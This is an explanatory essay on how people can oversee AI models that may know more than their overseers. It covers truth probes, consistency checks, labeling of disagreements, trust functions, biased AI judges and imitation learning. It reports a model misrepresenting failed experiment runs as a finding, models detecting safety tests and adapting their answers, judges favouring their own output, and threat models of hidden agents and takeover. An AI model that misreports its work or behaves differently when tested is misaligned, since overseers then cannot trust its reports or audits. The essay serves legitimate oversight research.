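Shared mistakes also affect how models grade each other. When nine models judged free-form answers from others without access to the correct ones, all nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Some of the answers on which the judge and the small model agreed were wrong.

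This problem may grow as models improve. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. All the tests were multiple choice, and the results are correlations, so they don't show why the errors converged. They also cover only models available by early 2025, so they don't show whether the trend has continued. If it has, agreement between capable models is now weaker evidence that they are right than it used to be.

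Agreement between a student and its own teacher is even weaker evidence. The student was trained to reproduce the teacher's labels, so their errors are not independent. Comparing the two models is therefore most useful before this training, when they have learned their mistakes separately.

### How much the answers vary

A single model can also disagree with itself. If someone asks it the same question many times, its answers may vary, and they can measure how much without knowing the right answer. The assumption is that a model that hasn't learned the answer will give different answers on different attempts.

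That catches only one kind of error. If the right answer is 10, a model that says 14 every time has an average squared error of 16, and so does a model that says 6 half the time and 14 the other half. The first model's answers have a variance of 0 and the second's have a variance of 16. In general,

average squared error = bias² + variance

where the bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance therefore gives the overseer a minimum for the error but no maximum. A model that has learned to predict what people believe could give the same false answer every time.

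*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how the errors of reasoning models from mid-2025 divide between bias and variance on science questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations, all with known targets. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. As models got larger, that share fell on easy tasks but stayed the same or rose on hard ones.

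For an overseer, this is moderately good news about long tasks, because repeating them should expose a larger share of the error. But separating bias from variance requires knowing the correct answers, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so an overseer without those answers can't tell how much error repetition has missed. Averaging the answers from many attempts makes the missed error harder to notice, because it removes the variance and leaves the bias. The averaged answers look dependable whether or not they are right.

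*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* examines a different kind of variance, the spread of a strong model's confidence scores. For each pair of responses, the score is the model's confidence in the one people preferred, based on the probabilities it assigns to the words of each response. At the study's main threshold, a blind-spot error occurs when the strong model gives the preferred response a score below 25% while the weak model gives it between 25% and 75%. The researchers measured the share of each strong model's errors that were blind-spot errors, using two datasets and four training methods that combined fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in different ways.

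Across these eight settings, models with more widely spread scores made a larger share of their errors in the weak model's blind spots. The rank correlation was 0.929, or 0.893 without the most extreme setting. In that setting, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.30 and 45.7% of the errors were in blind spots, compared with about 0.12 and 0.6% in the setting with the narrowest spread.

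Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. A model whose scores all lie near 50% can't make confident errors, including in blind spots. Computing the spread also requires labels, because each score refers to the response that people preferred. An overseer without labels could measure how far the scores lie from 50%, but this only shows how often the model is confident, rightly or wrongly.

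The spread doesn't always rank models correctly either. On one dataset, the model with the widest spread made 7.3% of its errors in blind spots, while another with a narrower spread made 16.2%. The two strong models had learned by the same method from differently trained weak models, so the researchers think it also matters where the weak model is uncertain. A wide spread can't identify the wrong answers, and with results from only eight settings, all using Llama models, it is at best a reason to examine a model more closely.

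### Consistency under rewording and reordering

In a consistency check, an overseer changes a question in a way that should either leave the answer the same or change it predictably. The overseer might reword the question, swap the order of the options or ask about the opposite claim. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which. If a model says "yes" to both a claim and its opposite for 10% of claims, at least 5% of its answers must be wrong.

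Such checks can reveal that a model is following a simple rule. For example, some of Mishra and colleagues' models had learned to choose option A, and swapping the options would have revealed this without an answer key.

Passing a check proves much less. A model that gives the wrong answer to every question is still consistent about a claim and its negation, because it labels every true claim false and every false claim true. A more demanding check, on combined claims, can catch it. If claim X is true and claim Y is false, the model labels X false but "X and Y" true, which is a contradiction.

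Passing every logical check would show only that a model's answers describe a possible world, which may not be the real one. In the vault example, if someone stole the diamond while the camera showed a faked picture, the human simulator would say that the diamond is in the room, that nobody has removed it and that the camera is working. These answers are consistent with each other, and rewording the questions wouldn't change them.

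Consistency is good evidence of truth only if no other rule that the model might follow is equally consistent. Methods that search for consistent answers in a model's activations similarly assume that truth stands out more than any other consistent property. Canavan and colleagues found that this assumption often fails, as with the political statements described earlier. When the task was to identify comments on news articles that had a quality other than toxicity, such as being sexually explicit, most methods picked out the toxic comments instead.

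Canavan and colleagues also tested two assumptions that an overseer couldn't easily check. Some of these methods rely on roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, so one test varied the share of correct math solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. In another, between half and all of the computer commands were safe, which resembles a real search for rare malicious code. They then mixed math solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would have produced confident predictions about the math and uncertain ones about the politics. No method did well reliably on any of these tests. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, only partly solved the problems.

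### Reading the answer from inside the model

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes a model's activations as input. Burns and colleagues trained one to find right answers. A probe might recover the right answer if a model represents it internally but outputs something else.

To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. On film and product reviews, it was to call a review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

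They trained probes only on Alice's easy questions, where people could check the answers, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true example above a random false one, so guessing would score 50%. Probes trained on the correct labels for Alice's questions scored 87% on her hard questions, and probes trained on Bob's own answers scored 53% when judged against the truth. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 79% on Bob's hard ones, recovering about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions weren't harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

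The training labels did not determine this result. Alice always tries to answer correctly, so a probe trained on her questions could learn either "what is correct" or "what the model is about to say", the same ambiguity as between the direct translator and the human simulator. In the middle layers, probes mostly still found the correct answer when Bob was answering, but in later layers they sometimes followed his false answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe worked nearly as well as at the best layer, judged only on the questions where they had trusted labels.

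Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a consistent direction in the activations without using labels, rarely made the mistake of following Bob's answer. But it was less accurate, recovering 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions, including the hard ones that nobody could label. It was also sensitive to wording. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question used the same template and none of it when templates were mixed. Adding a standard final question, "Is the statement factually correct?", brought the figure back up to 52%. Mixing templates hardly reduced the best labeled probe's performance.

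Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that needs no examples of false answers. It records the probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measures how far the scores for a new question depart from the usual pattern. The best versions ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's about 95% of the time. This alarm shows that the way the model answers has changed, which might be a useful reason to check, but it doesn't show what the right answer is.

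These models were a favorable case for probing. Each was trained to answer correctly as Alice and incorrectly as Bob, which encouraged it to represent the correct answers. The name in the prompt also marked exactly when it would answer falsely. A model trained only to predict its overseer would have no truthful persona like Alice on which to train a probe.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

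*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) reports that mismatches between a probe and the model's answer occur mostly where at least one of them is uncertain, so a mismatch doesn't by itself show hidden knowledge. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 52% and a probe gives it 47%, they disagree, but the model isn't concealing anything. The study attributes many mismatches to differences in how the probe and the output arrive at a prediction, and finds little sign that models represent an intent to say something false. A mismatch is more interesting when both are confident, although the probe can still be wrong.

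Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe no more accurate than the model can still help if its errors differ from those of the model and of the people who check it. Agreement between two models is informative under the same condition. In both cases the condition is hard to confirm, because someone has to know the right answers to find out whether the errors differ.

### Probes that learned something other than truth

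Later work has tested probes against rules that resemble truth in the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses, half in character and half from the ordinary assistant answering the same questions correctly. They then tested eight probes from earlier studies, all meant to detect truth, lies or deception.

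In the simplest version of the test, false answers always came with a character's instructions and true answers with the assistant's, so a probe could pass just by detecting the instructions. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the character's instructions, as though the character had given both. Many probes failed, especially in this second version.

To find out what the probes had learned instead, the researchers built three sets of questions in which another rule predicts the opposite of the truth:

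| Rule the probe may have learned | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| What the model is likely to say | The prompt gives examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. |
| What the current character believes | The instructions state that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, and that she may or may not say so. |
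| Whether the answer follows instructions | The model must put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer, 13, appears in round brackets and a wrong one, 11, in square brackets. |

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The test with Nora is the most relevant to oversight, because a probe that tracks her belief about 7 × 6 could also track an overseer's false belief about a diamond. Its output would then match what the overseer already thinks.

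The researchers trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding correct answers that broke instructions and incorrect ones that followed them. It passed all three tests and was the best at separating true from false answers under the characters. This suggests better training data can fix a known confusion. But someone first had to think of each rival rule and know the right answers, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun.

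A model's internal representation of truth may also change. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schouten and colleagues, which found that models represent truth differently in different contexts, and a 2026 study by Lampinen and colleagues, which found that the representation can change substantially during a conversation. A probe that works on short factual questions may therefore fail partway through a long task, even if the model still has the relevant knowledge.

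Newer methods replace the linear probe with a more capable reader. *Split Personality Training* describes two, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret activations. Its own method trains a second personality inside the model, with access to the same internal states. A more capable reader might find knowledge that no linear probe can, but it could also more easily learn what people believe. If it is trained only on questions that people can check, the labels don't distinguish between reporting what the model knows and reporting what people believe.

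Existing tests of probes provide little evidence about knowledge that nobody can check. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant had answered correctly in repeated trials, to test whether a probe could recover knowledge the model demonstrably had. Quirky models give the correct answer whenever Alice is in the prompt. In both cases, the researchers could have obtained the right answer by giving the model different instructions. In the vault, the overseer needs the probe to recover a fact that the model may never have output under any instructions, and that no person could confirm if it did.

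## Checking disagreements against trusted answers

An overseer who can get a few trusted answers should use most of them on inputs where the student disagrees with the overseer. Where the two give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the correct answer can't change the difference between their scores. Li and Cai proved that unlabeled data alone can't show whether the student or the overseer is better, but they also showed that the missing information can be small. An overseer choosing the best mixture of m teachers for a linear student has to estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is.

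### Sixty labels, spent two ways

Suppose a doctor and a student model have both graded a clinic's 100,000 retinal photographs, and their grades differ on 15,000 of them. Three specialists settle the right grade for 60 of those 15,000, picked at random. They find that the student corrected the doctor's error on 36 images, made a new error on 15 where the doctor was right, and was wrong along with the doctor on the other 9.

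Score each correction as +1, each new error as −1 and the rest as 0. The average score is (36 − 15)/60 = 0.35. Disagreements make up 15% of the pool, so the student's estimated gain over the doctor is

0.15 × 0.35 = 5.3 percentage points

The squared scores average 51/60 = 0.85, which gives a variance of 0.85 − 0.35² = 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.85. The margin of error at 95% confidence is therefore

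0.15 × 1.96 × 0.85/√60 = 3.2 points

The student is very probably better than the doctor, by somewhere between 2 and 8.5 points.

If the specialists had drawn their 60 images from the whole pool, only about nine would have been disagreements. The other 51 would have scored zero whatever the right grade was. The variance would be 0.15 × 0.85 − 0.0525² = 0.125 and the margin 1.96 × 0.353/√60 = 8.9 points, too wide to tell whether the student was better or worse. Narrowing the margin to 3.2 points would take about 460 labels.

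Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, studied this saving for developers who must decide whether a new model may replace an old one. If the models disagree on a share ρ of inputs and the developers will tolerate a loss of at most ε, the number of labels they need grows roughly as

- ρ²/ε² if they label only disagreements
- ρ/ε² if they label inputs without first checking where the models disagree

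The first approach therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1/ρ, and Balachandran proves that no method can do much better. Among replayed decisions that needed labels, the median was 327 labels with this approach and 2,906 with uniform labeling. Some decisions need no labels at all, because two models that disagree on 0.5% of inputs can't differ in accuracy by more than 0.5 percentage points. More than half of the harmless updates passed on that basis alone.

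The margin of 3.2 points assumes that the specialists decided on 60 labels in advance. If they checked the total after every label and stopped as soon as it favored the student, they would too often report an improvement that wasn't there. Balachandran uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. But when inputs changed in sudden bursts in simulations, intervals designed to miss the true average difference at most 5% of the time missed it 15.9% of the time. Using only recent data reduced the rate to 6.5%.

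The overseer must also choose which images to label before learning anything about the right answers. A clinic that sends images to the specialists because patients complained will overcount the mistakes of whichever grader it relied on. But it can let an AI model flag suspicious disagreements, as long as every disagreement has some chance of being selected and the clinic corrects for the unequal chances. If the specialists see a random half of the suspicious images and a random tenth of the others, each finding in the first group counts twice and each in the second counts ten times. With this weighting, the estimate stays unbiased even if the model flags the wrong images, although some labels are wasted.

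All of this requires a clear definition of disagreement. Two grades are either the same or different, but two essays almost never match word for word. Balachandran's guarantees don't cover open-ended text that a judge has to score.

### What the average leaves out

The 60 labels measure the gap in accuracy between the student and the doctor, but not how accurate either of them is. The student was right on 36 of the 60 disputed images and the doctor on 15, which correspond to 9% and 3.75% of the pool. Their overall accuracy also depends on the 85,000 images on which they agree. If all those shared grades are right, the student is 94% accurate and the doctor 88.75%. If a tenth of them are wrong, the figures fall to 85.5% and 80.25%, but the gap is still 5.25 percentage points.

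To find shared errors, someone has to check agreements too. If the specialists check 60 agreements and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the shared grades are wrong. The pool could still contain about 4,000 shared errors. Lowering the limit to 1% requires checking about 300 agreements and finding no mistakes.

Inputs on which models agree also matter when a model may decline to answer, because its confidence then has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compared candidate models under 108 conditions. Labeling every input on which at least two candidates disagreed, about 21% of the data on average, was always enough to determine which model was most accurate, but never which was best on a measure that also accounts for confidence.

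A positive average can hide a few serious new errors as well. Sorting the disagreements before sampling can reveal them, and this needs no trusted answers, because the two grades already show what kind of disagreement it is. Suppose that in 14,000 of the 15,000 disagreements the grades are one step apart, such as "mild" and "moderate". In the other 1,000, the doctor saw advanced disease and the student saw a healthy eye. A random sample of 60 would include only about four of these, so the specialists judge 40 images of the first kind and 20 of the second:

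| Disagreement | Share of pool | Judged | Corrections | New errors | Both wrong | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step apart | 14% | 40 | 26 | 8 | 6 | +6.3 points |
| Doctor says advanced, student says healthy | 1% | 20 | 4 | 15 | 1 | −0.55 points |

Each row's effect is its share of the pool times its average score, and the effects add up to a gain of about 5.8 points. But three quarters of the serious disagreements are new errors, so the student would miss about 750 cases of advanced disease that the doctor caught. This estimate comes from only 20 labels, so the true number could be from about 500 to 900.

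Whether the clinic should use the student depends on how bad those misses are. If an ordinary error counts as 1 point and a missed case of advanced disease as c points, the one-step disagreements gain 6.3 points, the four corrections in the second row add 0.2, and the misses subtract 0.75c. The student does more harm than good if c is above 6.5/0.75, or about 8.7. Most doctors would presumably consider missing one case of advanced disease far worse than confusing "mild" with "moderate" nine times.

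Severity can also matter when the doctor and the student are both wrong. If the right grade is "severe", a doctor who says "moderate" has made a smaller mistake than a student who says "healthy", but accuracy counts both answers as equally wrong.

The same sorting works for agreements. The specialists could concentrate on images that both graders called healthy, since nobody will follow up on a disease that both of them missed. They could also choose cases using warning signs that don't need labels, such as a student's answer changing when someone rewords the question, or activations that look unusual. They would need to make the same correction for unequal chances of selection.

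### Learning when to trust a weak label

A few trusted answers may also help with inputs that nobody checks, if a model can learn from them to recognize wrong labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call such a model a *trust function*. It estimates the chance that each of a teacher's labels is right, as a score between 0 and 1.

Their version is a small neural network that reads the teacher's activations at the last token of its answer. They train it on a task with known answers, where they can mark each of the teacher's labels as right or wrong. They then apply it to labels on another dataset, keep those with the highest scores and train the student on them. The table compares this with training on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels, and on the same number of correct answers:

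| Task and models | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Math, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Math, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
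| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Filtering beat random selection in every row. On knowledge questions, the students did about as well as those trained on correct answers in five of eight pairings and significantly better in one. A simpler filter, which kept only labels that two weak teachers agreed on, did worse. With it, the largest OLMo2 student reached 76.7%, and the largest Qwen3 student scored 85.1%, lower than with random selection.

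In mathematics, the Llama result is more convincing than the Qwen one. Filtering added only 0.6 points for the Qwen3 student shown, and earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at math even with spurious rewards. Llama models are much less prone to this. Random weak labels made the Llama student worse, while trusted ones recovered 92% of the gain from correct answers.

The chess results show less about transfer because the trust function was trained on the same puzzle collection it later filtered. Students also started at 0% largely because they didn't produce valid moves in the required format, so part of their improvement came from learning to write moves that way.

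The knowledge results may also overstate how well a trust function transfers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and applied it to five other datasets. But the large training set distributed with MMLU was compiled from other sources, including ARC and OpenBookQA, which account for three of the five. The function was therefore probably trained on many of those questions with their answers. For the Qwen3 teacher, the chance that it scored a random right label above a random wrong one was at least 99.7% on these three datasets. It was 85% and 76% on the other two, which probably better indicate how well the function would work on a new task.

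The function nearly stopped working when the task format changed. After training on chess, it ranked a right label above a wrong one only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%. It had learned signs of error specific to chess, or to how the teacher wrote chess moves.

An overseer also has to decide how many labels to keep. For the knowledge questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set this number by counting how many of the teacher's labels were right, which an overseer wouldn't know. They also describe a method that uses a small set of trusted answers from the new task. If n of those examples score above some threshold and a share r of their weak labels is wrong, then with 95% confidence the true error rate above that threshold is at most

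r + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 6 wrong labels out of 300, the upper limit on the error rate is 2% + 7.1% = 9.1%. In the paper's example, the method kept 16.1% of the labels, and their error rate was below the 10% target. The formula holds for a single threshold chosen in advance, so an overseer who tries many thresholds and picks the most convenient one needs a more conservative limit.

Two features make trust functions less useful for supervising very capable systems. They favor easy examples, as the ratings of the selected chess puzzles showed, so the student gets little guidance on the hard cases where its overseer is most likely to be wrong. They also take the teacher's activations as input, which a human overseer can't provide.

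### Who can check the best available judge

Trusted answers are only useful if their errors differ from the overseer's. Suppose the three specialists overlook the same faint lesions as the doctor and therefore mark 10 of the 36 corrections as new errors. The count becomes 26 corrections and 25 new errors, and the estimated gain falls from 5.3 points to 0.25. The clinic would wrongly conclude that the student had learned almost nothing beyond what the doctor knew.

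For now, experts can often provide better answers than the people who supervise a model. *Sandwiching* uses this to test methods of supervision. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than its overseers but less capable than experts. The overseers train the model as well as they can, and researchers use the experts' answers only at the end, to score the result. Ansh recommends this in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a shared test for methods that strengthen the overseer and methods that help the model generalize from weak labels. Burns and colleagues used a similar design, with a small model in place of the overseers.

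Experts can catch mistakes in a model's work that other readers may miss. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, which a reader without the relevant experience could easily have believed.

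In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, human evaluators compare each AI result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. With a success rate this low, the professional's work is still a good reference. It will be less reliable once models often outperform the professional, because an evaluator may then mistake an unfamiliar improvement for a fault.

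When no expert knows more than the model, overseers could test it on other tasks where they do have the answers. Ansh argues that these tasks needn't be easier than the ones overseers can't check. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as AI safety research, and people may be better at checking protocols only because they have worked on them for longer. Overseers could train a model on such hard problems and hope that what it learns transfers to other subjects. Ansh's intuition is that this is easier than transfer from easy problems to hard ones, though he concedes that the reverse is probably true for subjects as different as cryptography and population ethics. The trust function's performance dropped between chess and multiple-choice questions, which suggests that even a skill that seems general, such as recognizing a wrong answer, may not transfer to a new subject.

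Outcomes can settle some disputes that experts can't. If the doctor sees advanced disease and the student sees a healthy eye, the patient's later condition may show who was right. But the doctor will treat the patient in the meantime, and a good result could then mean that the treatment worked or that the patient never needed it. Outcomes also tend to arrive late, and mostly for decisions that somebody acted on. And they are useful only if they are measured accurately. In the vault example, the thief has tampered with the camera that is supposed to show the outcome.

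Disagreements about computer code are easier to check, because the overseer can run the program. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

A chess engine can judge moves better than any person, and people trust its judgment because it wins games. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the engine Stockfish to examine moves that their trust function had rated highly but that the dataset marked as wrong. Many of these moves were stronger than the official answers. When the researchers replaced the disputed moves with the official ones, which changed fewer than 5% of the labels, the 8-billion-parameter student's score fell from 38.0% to 36.2%. Some "new errors" found by comparison with official answers may therefore be corrections.

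A program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules, so a proof that passes is valid no matter who wrote it or how hard it is to follow. But people still have to write and understand the statement being proved, and they can leave something out. If an overseer asks for a program with a proof that its output is always in increasing order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the request. For most disputes, including whether an eye is diseased or which of two replies is more helpful, nobody knows how to write a formal statement that captures the question.

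In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who couldn't have found the right one alone. The hope is that checking an argument is easier than producing it. If one model claims that a dark spot on a retina is a hemorrhage and the other claims it is dust on the lens, the judge may only need to compare two photographs. Disagreements between student and overseer suit this method because they already supply two answers to defend. When student and overseer make the same error, someone has to assign a debater to argue against the answer they share. A skilled debater could also persuade the judge of something false, so experimenters need to test the judge's verdicts on questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't.

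### When the judge is also a model

AI models can be biased judges of the disputed cases, though using them would avoid the expense of labels from people. Models tend to be lenient toward others that make the same mistakes, as the comparison of nine AI judges showed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models also preferred their own output to better human work. A student that judges its own disagreements with the overseer would have the same bias, and so might another copy of it.

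Even a fairly accurate judge can create an improvement out of nothing. Take a task with two possible answers, on which student and overseer disagree 15% of the time and each is right in half of those cases. The real gain is zero. If the judge recognizes 95% of the cases where the student is right but only 70% of those where the overseer is, it will side with the student in

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5%

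of the disputes. The apparent gain is 15 × (0.625 − 0.375) = 3.75 points. Adding more labels from this judge would only make the clinic more confident of the wrong figure.

The overseer can correct for this after measuring both rates on disputes with trusted answers. If x is the share of disputes that the judge awards to the student, a its accuracy when the student is right and b its accuracy when the overseer is right, then the student's true share is

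(x − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the example this is (0.625 − 0.30)/0.65 = 50%, the correct value. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of a and b, and those values may differ for another subject or a newer model. A judge that only chooses which disputes go to people, as in Balachandran's method, avoids this problem.

### Students that suspect a test

An audit of a student also assumes that the student behaves the same way during the audit as in ordinary use. But models now often suspect they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release, in 96% of cases it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often recognize tests and may adapt their answers (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says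 newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can reveal that a scenario is a test.

A model's suspicion that it is being audited doesn't show that it changed its behavior. But if it did, the 60 judged disagreements would only show how the student behaves during audits. This is the weakness of testing on tasks with known answers. Ansh notes that a model could probably tell such tasks from the ones its overseers care about, and that a model with plans of its own could behave well only on the test tasks.

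For ordinary inputs, an overseer can take the sample from real use and get the trusted answers afterwards. By then the student has already graded the eye for a real patient, so there was no test for it to notice. The overseer can also compare how often the student disagrees in tests and in use, on inputs of the same kind, without needing trusted answers. If the rate is 15% in the clinic and 5% in the test, either the student is treating the two differently or the test images aren't as similar as they seem.

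Sampling from real use doesn't work for situations that are too rare and dangerous to wait for, such as a chance to disable a safety system. Overseers have to stage these situations or catch them as they occur. Catching them may be getting harder, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

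Ansh describes a stricter kind of staged test for models that might deliberately undermine their overseers. One team trains copies of the model to defeat a method of supervision, and another team must show that the method still works on those copies. This test may be too strict for methods that rely on a student generalizing well from weak labels. Some of these methods read the model's activations, so the attacking team has to be free to reshape those activations, which a real model might be unable to do by itself. Ansh did not see how to be confident that such methods would work on a model trying to defeat them.

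## Arguments for training a model to copy and for training it to judge

Developers choose what to train a model to do before anyone can audit it. They can train it to do what its overseer would do, or to work out the right answer even if that differs from the overseer's. Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that ordinary supervised learning already aims at copying. An object recognition system, for example, copies the people who labeled its images, and a translation system copies translators. The choice matters most for systems that take actions, because a wrong departure from the overseer can do damage before anyone checks it.

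### Copying as a safeguard

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced model trained only to imitate people would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A model that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the model to be indistinguishable from one. Cohen and Hutter don't extend this argument to models trained by reinforcement learning to get good long-term results, and they consider those models dangerous.

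They reply to six objections. One is Krueger's, which needs more space. The other five are:

| Objection | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part of the model that chooses might seize resources in order to predict better. | That part's choices have only ever affected a computation, so the simplest picture of its situation leaves out any effect on the outside world. |
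| The model might suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data, and then copy "mistakes" they insert to influence our world. | The same data have a simpler explanation without those beings. |
| A model continuing a story about an AI that takes over the world might act the story out. | The model imitates a human author, and no human author can write a plan that would really work. |
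| To imitate people who plan, the model must contain a planner, which might plan a takeover. | A planner only produces a plan for the goal and actions it receives. Nothing inside the model carries the plan out. |
| A hidden agent might imitate people during training and pursue its own goal later. | During training the agent only approves the imitation, which a constant could do as well, so training would wear the agent away. |

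The last reply is the least certain. Cohen and Hutter concede that it depends on the network's design and isn't a knockdown argument.

Their main argument also relies on how people have behaved in the situations they have faced. Nobody has ever run as a million copies working day and night, so there is no data on what a person would do with that much power. A commenter on the online post *Just Imitate Humans?* similarly worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

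### Planning without a person's limits

People plan, so a model that imitates their decisions well will probably learn to plan too. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that the model won't plan exactly as people do. For example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, or care about a goal only up to a point, while the model learns to plan without these limits. Such a model might seek power as a means to its goals.

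Cohen and Hutter answer that a model has to fit all of its data. No one on record has taken over the world just to be sure of finishing a task, and even the most painstaking human work, such as making ever smaller computer chips, does not resemble that. A model that predicted unlimited planning would be wrong about people constantly. A model that predicted human planning in most situations and unlimited planning in a few would be an oddly complicated explanation of the data.

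This is convincing against the extreme case but less so against milder ones. Suppose people plan ten weeks ahead and the model learns to plan twenty. On most tasks both would choose the same action, so training would hardly penalize the difference, just as it didn't penalize "go right" in the coin game. A model that plans only somewhat further ahead than people is also less dangerous than the extreme case, and Krueger grants that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless.

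A neural network might also learn to plan before it learns the limits people put on planning. That would be a problem if developers used the model too early, or if situations that reveal those limits were too rare in the training data for the model ever to learn the limits.

### When the model can't do what the person does

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano says he likes the idea of a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it, because it seems to rule out most catastrophes in a simple way. But students often fail to match their teachers even on the training data, and a robot may be physically unable to do what a person does. Christiano asks what an imitator would do in such cases. He thinks the idea has a serious flaw, which he illustrates with a robot that learns to stack blocks.

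The person stacks the blocks in 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot can stack them only by taking 10 seconds, but it can knock them over just as a person does. The results depend on how the robot behaves:

| Robot's behavior | Chance of doing the same as the person | Reverse KL from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | Infinite |
| Stacks slowly half the time, fails half the time | 2.5% | Infinite |
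| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 |

By both measures, the best imitation is to fail every time. Reverse KL is infinite for a robot that ever stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does. Forward KL is infinite for all three robots, because none of them can stack the blocks in 3 seconds, so it doesn't help. The person wants slow, successful stacking, which appears nowhere in the demonstrations.

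So training can't guarantee that the system will never do anything its user wouldn't do, and in this case the user wouldn't want that guarantee. Christiano thinks the sensible fallback is to reward the system, either for results or for how well a rater thinks its actions reproduce the intended behavior. This gives up some of the safety that made copying attractive, because the system is again searching for whatever scores highly.

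### Making the demonstration easier to copy

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person change the demonstration instead. The procedure involves Hugh, a person; Arthur, the AI system learning the task; and Eva, another AI system that tries to tell Hugh and Arthur apart.

1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the two results and guesses whose is whose.
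3. Arthur changes its behavior to look more like Hugh.
4. Hugh changes his behavior to look more like Arthur, but he must still complete the task.
5. They repeat this until Eva can't tell them apart, or until Hugh or Arthur can't get any closer to the other.

In the block-stacking example, Eva might first learn that the fast stacker is Hugh. Hugh then slows down to 10 seconds, so Eva can recognize Arthur only by its failures, and Arthur has to start stacking the blocks. In general, if Eva can recognize success and Hugh always succeeds, Arthur can't pass for Hugh without succeeding too.

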